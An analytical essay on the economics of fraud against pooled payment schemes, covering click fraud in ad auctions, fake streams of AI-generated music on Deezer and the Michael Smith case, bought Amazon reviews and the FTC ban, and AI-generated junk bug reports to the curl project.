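Wilbur and Zhu model two advertisers competing for one ad slot. Each bids an amount per click, and the higher bidder wins the slot and pays the lower bid for every click. An advertiser would make Δ more profit from having the slot for the whole period than from losing it. If the slot brings n real clicks, the advertiser can afford to pay up to Δ/n for each. Its best bid is exactly Δ/n, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays.

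If both advertisers know that r false clicks will arrive as well, they spread the same stake over more clicks:

b = Δ/(n + r)

Suppose two advertisers are bidding for a slot that brings 100 real clicks, and winning it is worth $200 more to each of them than losing it. Without fraud, each bids $2.00 per click and the winner spends $200. If they expect 25 false clicks as well, a fifth of the total, each bids a fifth less, or $1.60. The winner then pays for 125 clicks, which again costs $200.

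Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, made much the same argument in 2006. He said advertisers would notice the bad clicks and pay less, so "the system is, in fact, self-correcting".

It corrects the advertiser's bill, but the dishonest website still gets paid. Wilbur and Zhu note that the search engine's profit may fall because it passes more money to websites. Honest websites also lose income. Suppose 60 of the 100 real clicks come from the search engine's own results page and 40 from honest websites, while a dishonest website makes all 25 false ones. Websites receive 68% of what advertisers pay for their clicks, as on AdSense. The advertiser pays $200 with or without the fraud. Without it, the honest websites earn $54.40 and the search engine keeps $145.60. With it, the dishonest website takes $27.20, the honest ones earn $43.52, a fifth less than before, and the search engine keeps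 $129.28.

They lose it because the advertiser makes one bid for clicks from all sources. An advertiser that could bid separately for each website would lower its bid only for the dishonest one. Wilbur and Zhu recommend separate bids but knew of no ad network that allowed them for pay-per-click ads.

### When the amount of fraud is uncertain

All this assumes that advertisers know how many false clicks to expect. Wilbur and Zhu think it is more realistic to assume they don't, because advertisers have little idea where their ads will appear, and fraud varies widely between industries and search phrases. An advertiser therefore can't learn much about its own future clicks from overall averages, such as an industry group's estimate that 16.2% of all paid clicks in the third quarter of 2007, and 28.1% of those on other firms' websites, may have been fraudulent.

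An unsure advertiser can also protect itself with a budget. In the model, the winner sets a maximum number of clicks it will pay for. Once it reaches the maximum, its ad disappears and the other advertiser gets the slot for the rest of the period. With only two bidders, that other advertiser pays nothing.

If the average stays at 25 false clicks a week but they all come at once, one week in four has 100 and the others have none. Nobody knows in advance which week it will be. The two advertisers again have $200 each at stake. An advertiser would use a budget for more than 100 clicks only in a bad week, when the $200 is spread over 200 clicks and each is worth $1.00. If the price per click is above $1.00, the winner therefore budgets for only 100 clicks. In a bad week it loses the slot halfway through, and its rival gets the second half for free.

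On average, the winner holds the slot 87.5% of the time, which is worth $175. Losing the auction is worth $25, because the loser gets half of a $200 slot one week in four. So neither advertiser will pay more than $150 to win, or $1.50 a click. The search engine's revenue falls by a quarter, although the average number of false clicks hasn't changed.

Wilbur and Zhu prove that revenue always falls when the bidders are identical and limit their budgets. If A is the share of the time that the winner expects to hold the slot, the search engine earns

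Δ(2A − 1)

Each percentage point of time that the winning bidder loses costs the search engine two points of revenue, because the losing bidder gets that time for free. In the example, the advertisers end up $25 better off. This assumes nobody else wants the slot. With a third bidder waiting, the search engine would lose less.

The result changes when one advertiser values the slot much more than the other, as a hotel chain might when it bids on its own name. Suppose the slot is worth $600 to the chain and still $200 to its rival. Even in a bad week each click is worth $3.00 to the chain, so it sets no limit. The rival can no longer hope to get the slot for free, so it is willing to bid $1.75 a click, the full amount that each of 100 clicks would be worth to it. The chain pays that price on every click, real or false. It spends $175 in a normal week and $350 in a bad one, or $218.75 on average.

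| Situation | Price per click | Search engine's average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No false clicks | $2.00 | $200.00 |
| 25 false clicks, known in advance | $1.60 | $200.00 |
| 25 on average but uncertain, equal bidders | $1.50 | $150.00 |
| 25 on average but uncertain, one bidder with $600 at stake | $1.75 | $218.75 |

In the last case the search engine takes in more than it would without fraud, and the advertiser with the most at stake pays the difference. This possible gain is one reason to suspect that search engines tolerate fraud. But the table shows revenue before the search engine pays the websites. If clicks were divided as before and websites received a 68% share, the search engine would keep $141.40, which is $4.20 less than without fraud. It would gain from the fraud only if the websites' share were less than about 56%.

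Real auctions are also more complicated, since by 2007 both Google and Yahoo ranked bids partly by how often people clicked on the ad. Wilbur and Zhu find that in this kind of auction, even a known amount of fraud can raise or lower the search engine's revenue.

### Dividing a fixed sum

A pooled fund is a fixed sum that a scheme divides among contributors in proportion to their counted units. *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), a US Department of Justice indictment for streaming fraud, describes how music streaming uses such funds. A streaming service generally pays a percentage of its revenue into a pool for songwriters and publishers, and another into a pool for performers and record companies. Each pool is split according to plays.

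Let the fund be P, with G genuine plays and F false ones. A musician with g genuine plays would receive Pg/G if there were no fraud. With fraud, the musician receives

Pg/(G + F) = (1 − s) × Pg/G

where s = F/(G + F) is the false share of all counted plays. Every honest musician therefore loses exactly the share s. If a fund of $1,000 covers 100,000 genuine plays, each play earns one cent. Another 25,000 false plays make s equal to 20% and cut the rate to 0.8 cents. A musician with 5,000 plays gets $40 instead of $50, and the cheat gets $200.

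Honest websites lost the same percentage in the auction when advertisers expected 25 false clicks for every 100 real ones. But an advertiser who suspects more fraud can lower its bid, limit its budget or stop advertising. A listener pays the same monthly fee whatever anyone plays, and the service pays out the same percentage of its revenue, so all of the cheat's income comes from other musicians and whoever shares their royalties.

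The loss is also hard to see. An advertiser can compare its clicks with its sales, but a musician sees only a payment per play, which is often less than a cent and varies for many other reasons. If 2% of plays are false, a musician who earns $500 loses $10 and has no way to tell, and even a star who earns $1 million may not be able to tell that $20,000 is missing.

### AI-generated music on Deezer

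The French streaming service Deezer has published the most detailed counts of AI-generated music. It began identifying fully AI-generated tracks in January 2025, when they made up about 10% of daily uploads, and the share passed half in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The table combines Deezer's percentages with the daily numbers it gave at the time. The 2025 numbers come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, and the April 2026 figure comes from Venable (2026), which does not name the service. The last column is calculated from the other two.

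| Month | AI-generated tracks per day | Share of uploads | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | just over 50% at peak | about 90,000 |

The number of other tracks hardly changed when generated music arrived, so there is no sign here that honest musicians have stopped contributing. This is weak evidence, since the rounded figures could hide a small decline and some of the other tracks may contain AI-generated parts. Musicians also have reasons to release music that have little to do with royalties.

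The newest figures, from Deezer's October announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), are again nearly 90,000 tracks a day and more than half of uploads on peak days. Either growth has paused or Deezer has not updated the numbers.

Wendel also gives a total of over 42 million AI-generated tracks detected between January 2025 and August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the daily counts. Deezer had detected 13.4 million by the end of 2025, so it would have had to detect about 29 million more in the next eight months, or almost 120,000 a day. Perhaps the total includes older tracks that Deezer identified later.

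Like Deezer, Apple Music receives a lot of generated music. Its executives say that more than a third of its uploads are fully AI-generated, The Next Web reports.

A pooled fund pays out according to plays, so uploads alone take no money from anyone. Fully AI-generated tracks received 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of plays across the whole catalogue.

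The 85% figure is for the worst month, not the average for the year. Deezer (2026) said in a January announcement that it varied "depending on the month". In November 2025, the company had put the maximum at 70% and the AI-generated share of plays at only about 0.5%.

Most false plays on Deezer in 2025 still seem to have gone to music that people made, at least in part, which is the older kind of streaming fraud. If generated tracks drew 3% of plays, the highest estimate, and 85% of those were false, then false plays of generated tracks made up about 2.6% of all plays, or roughly a third of the 8% that Deezer judged fraudulent. If they drew 1%, they accounted for about a tenth of the fraudulent plays. A play of a generated track was, however, up to ten times as likely to be false as the average play.

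### What filtering saves

If Deezer had paid for every play in 2025, the 8% it identified as fraudulent would have cost honest musicians 8% of their streaming income, with generated tracks accounting for at most about 2.6 percentage points. Deezer excludes the plays it identifies as fraudulent from the royalty calculation, so they cost honest musicians nothing. The company describes the remaining effect on human artists as minimal.

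It may be right, but the 8% includes only the fraud that Deezer found. Out of every 100 plays, Deezer removes eight and pays for 92. If its filter catches nine in ten false plays, about one of the 92 is false, and honest musicians lose about 1% of their income. If the filter catches only half, eight of the 92 are false and the loss is almost 9%. Deezer does not give a catch rate for false plays. The 99.8% accuracy it advertises is for recognizing generated songs. A filter can also mistake real plays for false ones, and the musician may lose all the income from them.

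Some people play generated tracks because they want to hear them. In a month when 85% of the plays of generated tracks are fraudulent, the genuine ones make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays on the service. These genuine plays earn royalties and leave less for everyone else, but they are not false contributions, since somebody chose to listen. They are added competition for human musicians, which a fraud filter can't reduce.

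The competition may be stronger on other services, because Deezer keeps generated tracks out of its recommendations, which presumably lowers their share of plays. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Most of them probably didn't know, since 74% of streaming users in the accompanying survey thought they had none. But one track in a playlist could mean very little listening, and Deezer has an interest in the subject because it sells its detection software to other companies.

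People often confuse competition with fraud when they estimate the damage. The Next Web mentions a projection that "AI-music fraud" could cost musicians and songwriters as much as $4 billion a year by 2028. Deezer, which took part in a study with a very similar figure, says up to €4 billion of creators' revenue is at risk from AI, and does not attribute this to fraud.

### The Michael Smith case

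Michael Smith, the North Carolina musician, took money from streaming funds for about seven years. According to the US Department of Justice, he began around 2017 by opening thousands of accounts under false names, using email addresses bought in bulk. He paid people in the United States and abroad to fill in the registration forms. He favoured family plans, which cost less per user, and paid with debit cards issued to imaginary employees of his company. Software on rented cloud computers then played his songs continuously.

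In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of what this could earn. He had 1,040 accounts, and each could play about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes around the clock, for a total of 661,440 plays a day. At half a cent each, the plays would bring in $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

By these numbers, each account earned around $95 a month, many times the price of a subscription. This was possible because a service doesn't cap what an account's plays earn at its subscription fee. An account that plays music all day takes far more out of the fund than it puts in, and other people's subscriptions cover the difference.

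Smith soon ran short of songs. He first used a music publicist's catalogue, and he tried selling false plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs to keep the plays per song inconspicuous. "We need to get a TON of songs fast", he wrote to two partners in December 2018. By then he had started working with the head of an AI music company, who later supplied the tracks. Smith gave them randomly generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calorie Event".

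Under a contract from February 2019, the AI company was to deliver between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. That June, Smith reported earning about $110,000 a month, of which the company's head and a music promoter each received 10%. Anyone can now make songs with generators such as Suno and Udio, so a cheat starting today could probably keep most of that share but would still have to pay for the accounts. Between 2020 and 2023, Smith put $1.3 million of his royalties on the debit cards that paid for his.

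Some of that money returned to the streaming services as subscription fees, part of which went into the royalty funds, so other musicians lost somewhat less than Smith collected. The indictment puts his royalties at more than $10 million. In February 2024 he boasted of $12 million from over 4 billion plays since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play.

Several companies had suspected him long before then. In March 2018 a distributor, which delivers music to streaming services, told him that one of his songs showed signs of abuse. In October the distributor said it would remove all his releases after complaints from several services. A streaming service accused him the following March. Smith denied each accusation, and within three months of the last one he was earning $110,000 a month.

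The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that distributes some of the royalties owed to songwriters, stopped paying him in the spring of 2023. In one month of that year his accounts still produced 80.9 million plays, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). The daily average for that month is about four times the rate he had calculated in 2017. The services clearly failed to filter out a great many of his plays, though nobody can infer from a single case what share of false plays they catch.

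Prosecutors charged Smith in 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. He pleaded guilty to the wire fraud conspiracy in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*). The maximum sentence was five years. Prosecutors wanted a sentence closer to four years (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). On October 6, Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, 2026, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*).

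Under the indictment, the forfeited money would go to the United States government. Working out what each musician lost would mean recalculating about seven years of royalty funds for every service Smith used. Most musicians would probably be owed very little.

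## Who pays for bought reviews

When a merchant buys a review, the merchant and the reviewer both gain, so neither has a reason to complain. Shoppers and competing sellers lose, and perhaps so does the website that publishes the review.

### How Amazon sellers buy reviews

Research assistants for *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". Between March and October 2020, the researchers counted about 23 groups on an average day, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new review requests a day, although many people and posts appeared in several groups. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, and new ones soon replaced them.

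A seller posts a picture of the product, and an interested member replies by private message. The seller sends search terms instead of a link, because Amazon might notice a link. The member finds the product, buys it at full price, waits about ten days and posts a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos. The seller then refunds the purchase through PayPal. For about 15% of products the seller also pays a commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15. Sellers accept only people in the United States who have already reviewed other products on Amazon.

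The refund depends on the five stars. In Amazon's own Vine program, by contrast, reviewers get free products but can write what they like.

From October 2019 to June 2020, the assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews, and the researchers followed those products on Amazon. They were ordinary goods of many kinds, and the most common, humidifiers, made up about 1% of the sample. The median product cost $24, had been on sale for five months, and had 45 reviews and a rating of 4.5 stars. Almost none came from a well-known brand. The researchers found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products, and 84% of those sellers were in China.

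### What a review costs and what it has to earn

The seller refunds the price to the reviewer but also receives it from Amazon, so most of the price cancels out. What remains is

cost of one review = M + P(t + f + c) + K

where M is the cost of making the product, P its price, t the sales tax rate, f PayPal's fee, c Amazon's commission and K any extra payment to the reviewer. He and colleagues use 6.56% for tax, 2.9% for PayPal and, in many categories, 8% for Amazon. Each ordinary sale earns the seller P(1 − c) − M. Dividing the cost of a review by this profit gives the number of extra sales that would pay for it.

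The example compares two products that both sell for $25. Product A costs less to make because its quality is lower. The dollar amounts below are calculated from the formula, with no extra payment to the reviewer.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Cost of one bought review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on an ordinary sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

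Buying reviews favors the worse product, which is cheaper to give away and earns more from each customer it attracts. A seller whose product costs about 37% of its price to make needs only one extra sale to recover the cost of a review, and He and colleagues think that many cheap imports have margins of this size. This calculation leaves out the risk of punishment and assumes that a review attracts as many customers to a bad product as to a good one.

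Sabotaging a competitor costs more than buying good reviews for one's own product. A bad review of a competitor's $25 product would cost $27.37 in price, tax and PayPal fees, and the competitor would keep the proceeds. This may be why He and colleagues expect few bought one-star reviews on Amazon.

### Do bought reviews raise sales?

After the first Facebook post for a product, its weekly average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Ratings began to fall after about two weeks. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20.

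Those numbers alone don't show that the reviews raised sales. Sellers tended to start buying reviews after sales had fallen, and some of those sales might have recovered anyway. Many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. The paid reviewers' own purchases also count as sales. The average product had been getting about six reviews a week, so if most of the new reviews were bought, the purchases behind them could account for all four extra units.

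Amazon accidentally provided a way around these problems in mid-March 2020, when it suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products started recruiting reviewers between two weeks before the middle of this purge and one week after it, so they tried to buy reviews but got little or no increase. He and colleagues compared these products with 1,307 others whose sellers had recruited at other times. The sellers caught in the purge presumably still refunded purchases, so the comparison should also remove much of the effect of paid reviewers buying the product.

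Amazon ranks products by sales, and a lower number means more sales. The rank number rose by about 22% for the unlucky products and fell by about 16% for the others, so successfully buying reviews left a product's rank number about 31% lower than it would otherwise have been. (He et al. put the difference at 45.5%, measured as a percentage of the lower number.) The 31% estimate is imprecise because there were only 74 unlucky products, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 45%.

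The 74 unlucky products were also older and had more reviews, which the researchers tried to correct for by matching them with similar products. A harder problem is that the purge coincided with the start of the pandemic. The method removes changes that affected all products in the same week, but not changes that affected these 74 differently. When the researchers pretended that the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference disappeared, which makes a coincidence less likely. I consider the direction of the effect well established and its size approximate.

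### Advertising or deception

A bought review might do no harm if the product is good. A new product without reviews has trouble attracting the customers who would write them. A seller that knows its product is good could pay for the first few reviews and let satisfied customers supply the rest. A seller with a poor product would gain less, because disappointed customers would soon lower the rating again.

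He and colleagues describe a 2006 model by Dellarocas in which this happens. If each improvement in rating increases demand by more than the last, sellers of good products gain most from buying reviews, so they buy more of them. Ratings then distinguish good products from bad ones better than they would without the cheating. The assumption about demand is plausible on a site where the highest-rated products appear first in search results and get most of the attention.

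Few sellers in the Facebook groups started buying reviews when their products were new. Of the roughly 1,500 products, only 17 had been on Amazon for less than a week and 94 for less than a month when the buying began. This doesn't fit the usual account, in which sellers buy reviews early and ratings hold up afterwards.

Ratings also fell. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a shorter account by the same researchers, reports an average weekly rating of 4.4 stars when recruiting stopped and 4.1 eight weeks later. Sales fell too, even though the products kept most of their improved position in Amazon's search results. Products listed for less than 60 days when they started buying reviews did worst. Two months after the buying stopped, more than a fifth of their new ratings were one-star.

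Part of this change is arithmetic. If half of a product's new reviews are bought and the seller stops buying, the share of one-star reviews doubles without any customer becoming less satisfied. But ratings also ended up lower than they were before the buying began, which is more telling. Some customers may have given one star to correct a rating they thought was too high, but they would still have been disappointed by what they bought. He et al. also found that these one-star reviews focused more on product quality than other one-star reviews did.

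Products whose sellers bought reviews started with an average rating of 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, which seems to support the advertising view. But sellers may have run earlier campaigns that the researchers missed, so the 4.4 average may itself include bought reviews.

On balance, the evidence suggests that bought reviews deceive shoppers, at least when they come from the kind of seller that recruits reviewers on Facebook. The evidence on how much shoppers lose is less direct, because a star rating doesn't measure the value of a purchase. According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, rating manipulation "is deceiving and harming consumers". The abstract of the version published in 2022 says only that sellers use manipulation mostly for low-quality products.

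Restaurants show a similar pattern. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used reviews removed by Yelp's filter as a proxy for fake ones. He and colleagues report that the study found more of these reviews for restaurants with low ratings, independent restaurants and restaurants with more close competitors. An independent restaurant may have little besides its Yelp reviews to persuade new customers, whereas a chain has a reputation beyond Yelp. The proxy includes any honest reviews the filter removed by mistake and misses the fake ones it let through.

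### Dividing the loss

Measuring what shoppers lose to fake reviews requires knowing which product is better. For *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) had 10,000 people in Britain choose among five products at the same price on an imitation of Amazon. One product was worse than the others, and participants who saw fake positive reviews of it were more likely to choose it. The estimated loss was about 12 cents for every dollar spent. It was smaller among people who didn't trust reviews, and teaching people about fake reviews beforehand reduced it by 44%.

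At that rate, 100 shoppers who each spend $25 would lose about $300 between them. The average loss across Amazon as a whole would be lower, because many searches turn up no bought reviews. The experiment also put the fake reviews on the worst product by design, so it can't show whether bad products are the ones that use them. The Facebook evidence suggests that they often are.

The earlier example shows who bears the rest of the loss. Suppose one bought review persuades five shoppers to buy product A instead of product B. They pay the same $25 for something worse. B's seller misses out on $3 per sale, or $15 in total. A's seller earns $40 from the five sales and paid $19.37 for the review, for a net gain of $20.63. Amazon's commission is $2 whichever product the shoppers choose, and it earns another $2 when the paid reviewer buys the product. The reviewer keeps a free product.

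In this example the platform loses nothing at first, and it would gain if the review attracted shoppers who would otherwise have bought nothing. It loses later if disappointed customers stop trusting its ratings or shop elsewhere. How hard a platform fights the fraud depends partly on how much weight it gives to that later loss.

B's seller could buy reviews too, but it would need 8.1 extra sales to pay for each one, while A's seller needs 2.4. Buying reviews to match the cheat is therefore most expensive for the seller with the better product. Shoppers' caution doesn't fully protect that seller either, because shoppers who expect bought reviews, like advertisers who expect false clicks, may discount every five-star rating, including those that honest sellers earned.

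### When the text is free

The cost formula doesn't include writing. In the Facebook groups, reviewers write the text themselves, usually for only the refund, so a language model mainly saves them some time. It could save the seller at most the commission, an extra payment offered for 15% of products. Most sellers pay no commission and would save nothing. For product A, an average commission of $6.24 raises the cost of a review from $19.37 to $25.61, so the cost would fall by about a quarter if reviewers no longer asked for a commission because writing had become effortless.

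A seller could save more by doing without the reviewer. Sellers recruit real customers partly because bots and badly paid foreign workers write reviews that Amazon is more likely to filter out. A language model removes the problem of poor English. A seller who controlled the buyer's account could buy its own product and get it back, or mail an empty box. For product A, this would cost only the sales tax and Amazon's commission, $3.64 in total, plus postage and the cost of the account. Excluding postage and the account, less than half an extra sale would cover the cost of the review.

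The difficult part of posting a bought review is getting an account with an American address, a way to pay and a believable history of purchases and reviews. Phone verification for a new account costs cents, but the account has no history. A seller who wants hundreds of reviews needs many established accounts, and Amazon can delete all of an account's reviews once it suspects the account.

Many review sites don't require a purchase, so the saving there is much greater. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the home-repair company Premium Home Service created thousands of online profiles for fictitious local businesses and posted fake five-star reviews to dilute real customers' one-star reviews. Raising an average from one star to four takes three five-star reviews for every one-star review, and raising it to 4.5 takes seven. If each fake cost $19.37, as for product A, offsetting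 a single one-star review would cost $58 to reach four stars or $136 to reach 4.5. On a site where anyone can post, each fake takes a few minutes to write, or almost no time with a language model.

To find out how far AI has changed the trade in bought reviews, researchers would need to know who paid for a review or whether the reviewer had used the product, which is why He and colleagues went to the Facebook groups. Counting AI-written reviews would not be enough, because an honest customer may use a chatbot to tidy up a complaint and a paid reviewer may write by hand.

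### The American ban

In August 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission banned most of this trade (*Federal Trade Commission Announces Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials*, 2024). Businesses may not write, sell or knowingly buy reviews by people who don't exist or haven't used the product, such as AI-generated fake reviews. They also may not pay for a review on condition that it is positive or negative, which rules out refunds in exchange for five stars. The rule also covers undisclosed reviews by company insiders, the suppression of bad reviews, and fake followers and views. Real customers can still use a chatbot to help write their reviews, because the ban depends on deception rather than on how the text was produced.

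The FTC could already sue over fake reviews, but a Supreme Court decision had made it harder to recover money for consumers. The rule, in effect since October 21, 2024, lets it seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation from those who knowingly break it. In the example, product A's seller made $20.63 from a review, so even a 1 in 2,500 chance of paying the full penalty would make the review unprofitable. Deterrence therefore depends much more on the likelihood of having to pay than on the size of the fine.

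Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025 the FTC sent ten warning letters, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. In April 2026 it brought a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, that customers got free or discounted products for five-star reviews, and that bots posted software-generated comments on its social media pages.

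TruHeight and its two owners settled for $4 million, but they will pay only $750,000 because they can't afford the rest, the FTC reports. The settlement also covers unsupported health claims, so we can't tell how much of it is for the reviews. The case against Premium Home Service followed on May 11. The government is asking for civil penalties in that case, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

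The fashion retailer Shein agreed in November to pay a much larger sum, $100 million, over allegations that included suppressing negative reviews (CBS News' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle federal claims* (2026)). Hiding a one-star review raises the average rating, as adding five-star ones does, and costs even less. But the allegations also concerned delivery promises and customer service, so most of the money may have little to do with reviews.

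The FTC has retreated from pursuing companies that supply the text of fake reviews. In 2024 it took action against Rytr, whose AI writing service included a tool for generating customer reviews. It later cancelled the resulting order on its own initiative, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls exceptionally rare. The cancellation may matter little on Amazon if accounts and purchases are the main obstacles to posting fake reviews, but it could matter more on sites that let anyone post.

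The typical seller in the Facebook groups is harder to penalize than any of these companies. Shein is based in Singapore, but it has a large American business to protect. A small seller in Shenzhen with a replaceable brand name may be judgment-proof, meaning that nobody can make it pay a fine, however large. Amazon can at least delete the seller's reviews. Amazon eventually removed about 43% of the reviews on the products that He and colleagues followed. But removal took more than 100 days on average, and most of the buying campaigns had lasted less than a month.

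## Bug bounties and the cost of human review

A software company examines a bug report before paying for it, whereas an ad network charges for clicks automatically and Amazon publishes bought reviews without knowing who paid for them. This should make bug bounties hard to cheat, and few false reports earn anything. But reviewers can't tell which reports are real without reading them, so false reports take up their time and make every real flaw more expensive to find.

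### Reading time per real flaw

If reviewers spend h hours on the average report and a share v of the reports is valid, then

review hours per valid report = h / v

Some of the best numbers come from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg (2025), estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four members of the project's security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. If 15% of reports are valid, the team spends 10 to 80 person-hours on review for each real flaw, and if only 5% are valid, it spends 30 to 240.

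Other projects seem to spend similar amounts of time. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation speaks of two to eight hours of a maintainer's time per report. (Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after open-source software, whose code anyone can read.)

At $50 an hour, 30 to 240 hours of reading reports would cost $1,500 to $12,000. The average reward for a real flaw in curl was $1,220, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*, so the reading could easily cost more than the rewards.

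The formula hides a difference between obvious junk and convincing junk. Stenberg wrote in the same post that the worst reports took only a few minutes to dismiss, and that a large share of them was usually not a problem. A long, plausible report on a flaw that doesn't exist could take much longer. Separating the two kinds of reading time gives

review hours per valid report = h_real + h_false × (1 − v) / v

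Suppose a valid report takes 12 person-hours to review. If a false one takes ten minutes, a fall in the valid rate from 15% to 5% raises the review time per valid report, including time spent on false ones, from about 13 hours to 15. If a false one takes six hours, the same fall raises it from 46 hours to 126. Language models can therefore do more damage by making false reports convincing than by increasing their number.

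### curl's bounty from 2019 to 2026

curl started its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, the platform that handles reports for many such programs. It paid roughly $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one. In the first five and a half years it received 477 reports. Of these, 73 described real vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could use, and 92 described ordinary bugs. Another 311 were neither. The rewards went to 27 people, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, earned more than a third of the money. Stenberg called the program an undisputed success.

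Reports began to get worse in late 2024. By July 2025 about two were arriving each week, and only 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Stenberg classed about 20% as "AI slop", so most of the invalid reports were not obviously machine-made, although he suspected that AI had misled many of their senders too. The team of seven received eight reports in one week, which meant 12 to 96 person-hours of work by his estimate of the time each report took. Some members might have only three hours a week for curl.

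The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg hoped this would remove the incentive to submit invented flaws. He had considered charging people to submit reports, but decided that handling the money would be troublesome and that the fee would deter some honest reporters.

curl also left HackerOne and began taking reports through GitHub. Far fewer arrived in February. But GitHub's system did not suit the team, partly because it emailed whole reports about secret flaws and had no way to publish the invalid ones. As Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl security moves again*, the project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. He did not know whether the junk would return with it.

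Reports returned in far greater numbers, and they were much better. By the time Stenberg wrote *The pressure* that spring, more than one was arriving a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. More than 15% were valid again, up from less than 5%, so curl was receiving about six times as many real vulnerabilities as in 2025.

The curl project was also receiving more reports that did not describe vulnerabilities. For every 100 reports in 2025, about 95 fell into this group, and in spring 2026 about 170 out of 200 did. Many of these were at least useful, since about 43% of 2026 reports described ordinary bugs, compared with 19% in the program's early years.

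By the formula, finding each real flaw again took 10 to 80 hours of review, as it had before 2025. But the formula measures review time per flaw, and the team now had to read twice as many reports. Reviewing seven reports a week would take 10 to 84 person-hours, not counting repairs. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

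In July curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. They went back to working on new features, fixed gaps in the documentation and took some time off. When the pause ended, Stenberg said he knew of no harm from it, but that it was too early to be sure.

### What improved the reports

What happened at curl is hard to explain because the rewards, the reporting channel and the AI models all changed within weeks of one another. The number of reports fell in February, after the changes to the rewards and the channel. In March curl returned to its old channel without restoring rewards, and reports soon passed their old volume, so rewards were not needed to attract them in large numbers.

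Better models probably explain most of the extra volume. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates the start of AI-driven volume on HackerOne to February, when more advanced models and tools came out. Stenberg reports on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend in an informal poll he ran on the social network Mastodon. These projects probably had not all just stopped paying.

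AI use also spread quickly where rewards continued. The security company Wordfence pays people who report flaws in WordPress software and asks them whether they used AI. The share who said yes rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% the following spring, according to its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026).

Models alone do not explain the lack of junk at curl, because several programs that still paid received a lot of it. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a HackerOne competitor, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason.

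Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs* that Google warned in March about invented and trivial bugs. Models improved over the next half year, but when Google froze open-source reports in October, the vast majority of automated submissions were still invalid, according to Markovic.

Rewards alone don't seem to explain why curl received so many more reports in 2025. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that also paid for reports, such as Ruby, Rails and Node.js. Their report volume stayed flat or fell slightly, while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg could not explain why curl suffered more.

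At least one of them, Node.js, soon did. It received more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, when it still offered rewards, and said this was more than its team could handle. It then began limiting reporters without a good record. Perhaps a reward attracts junk only once enough people have used their tools on a project, and curl may have reached that point early because it is unusually well known.

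The most plausible explanation is that better models brought both the extra volume and most of the good reports, while ending rewards kept much of the junk away. The effect of ending rewards is less certain. To test it properly, curl would have to bring rewards back and change nothing else, which its overloaded team has little reason to do.

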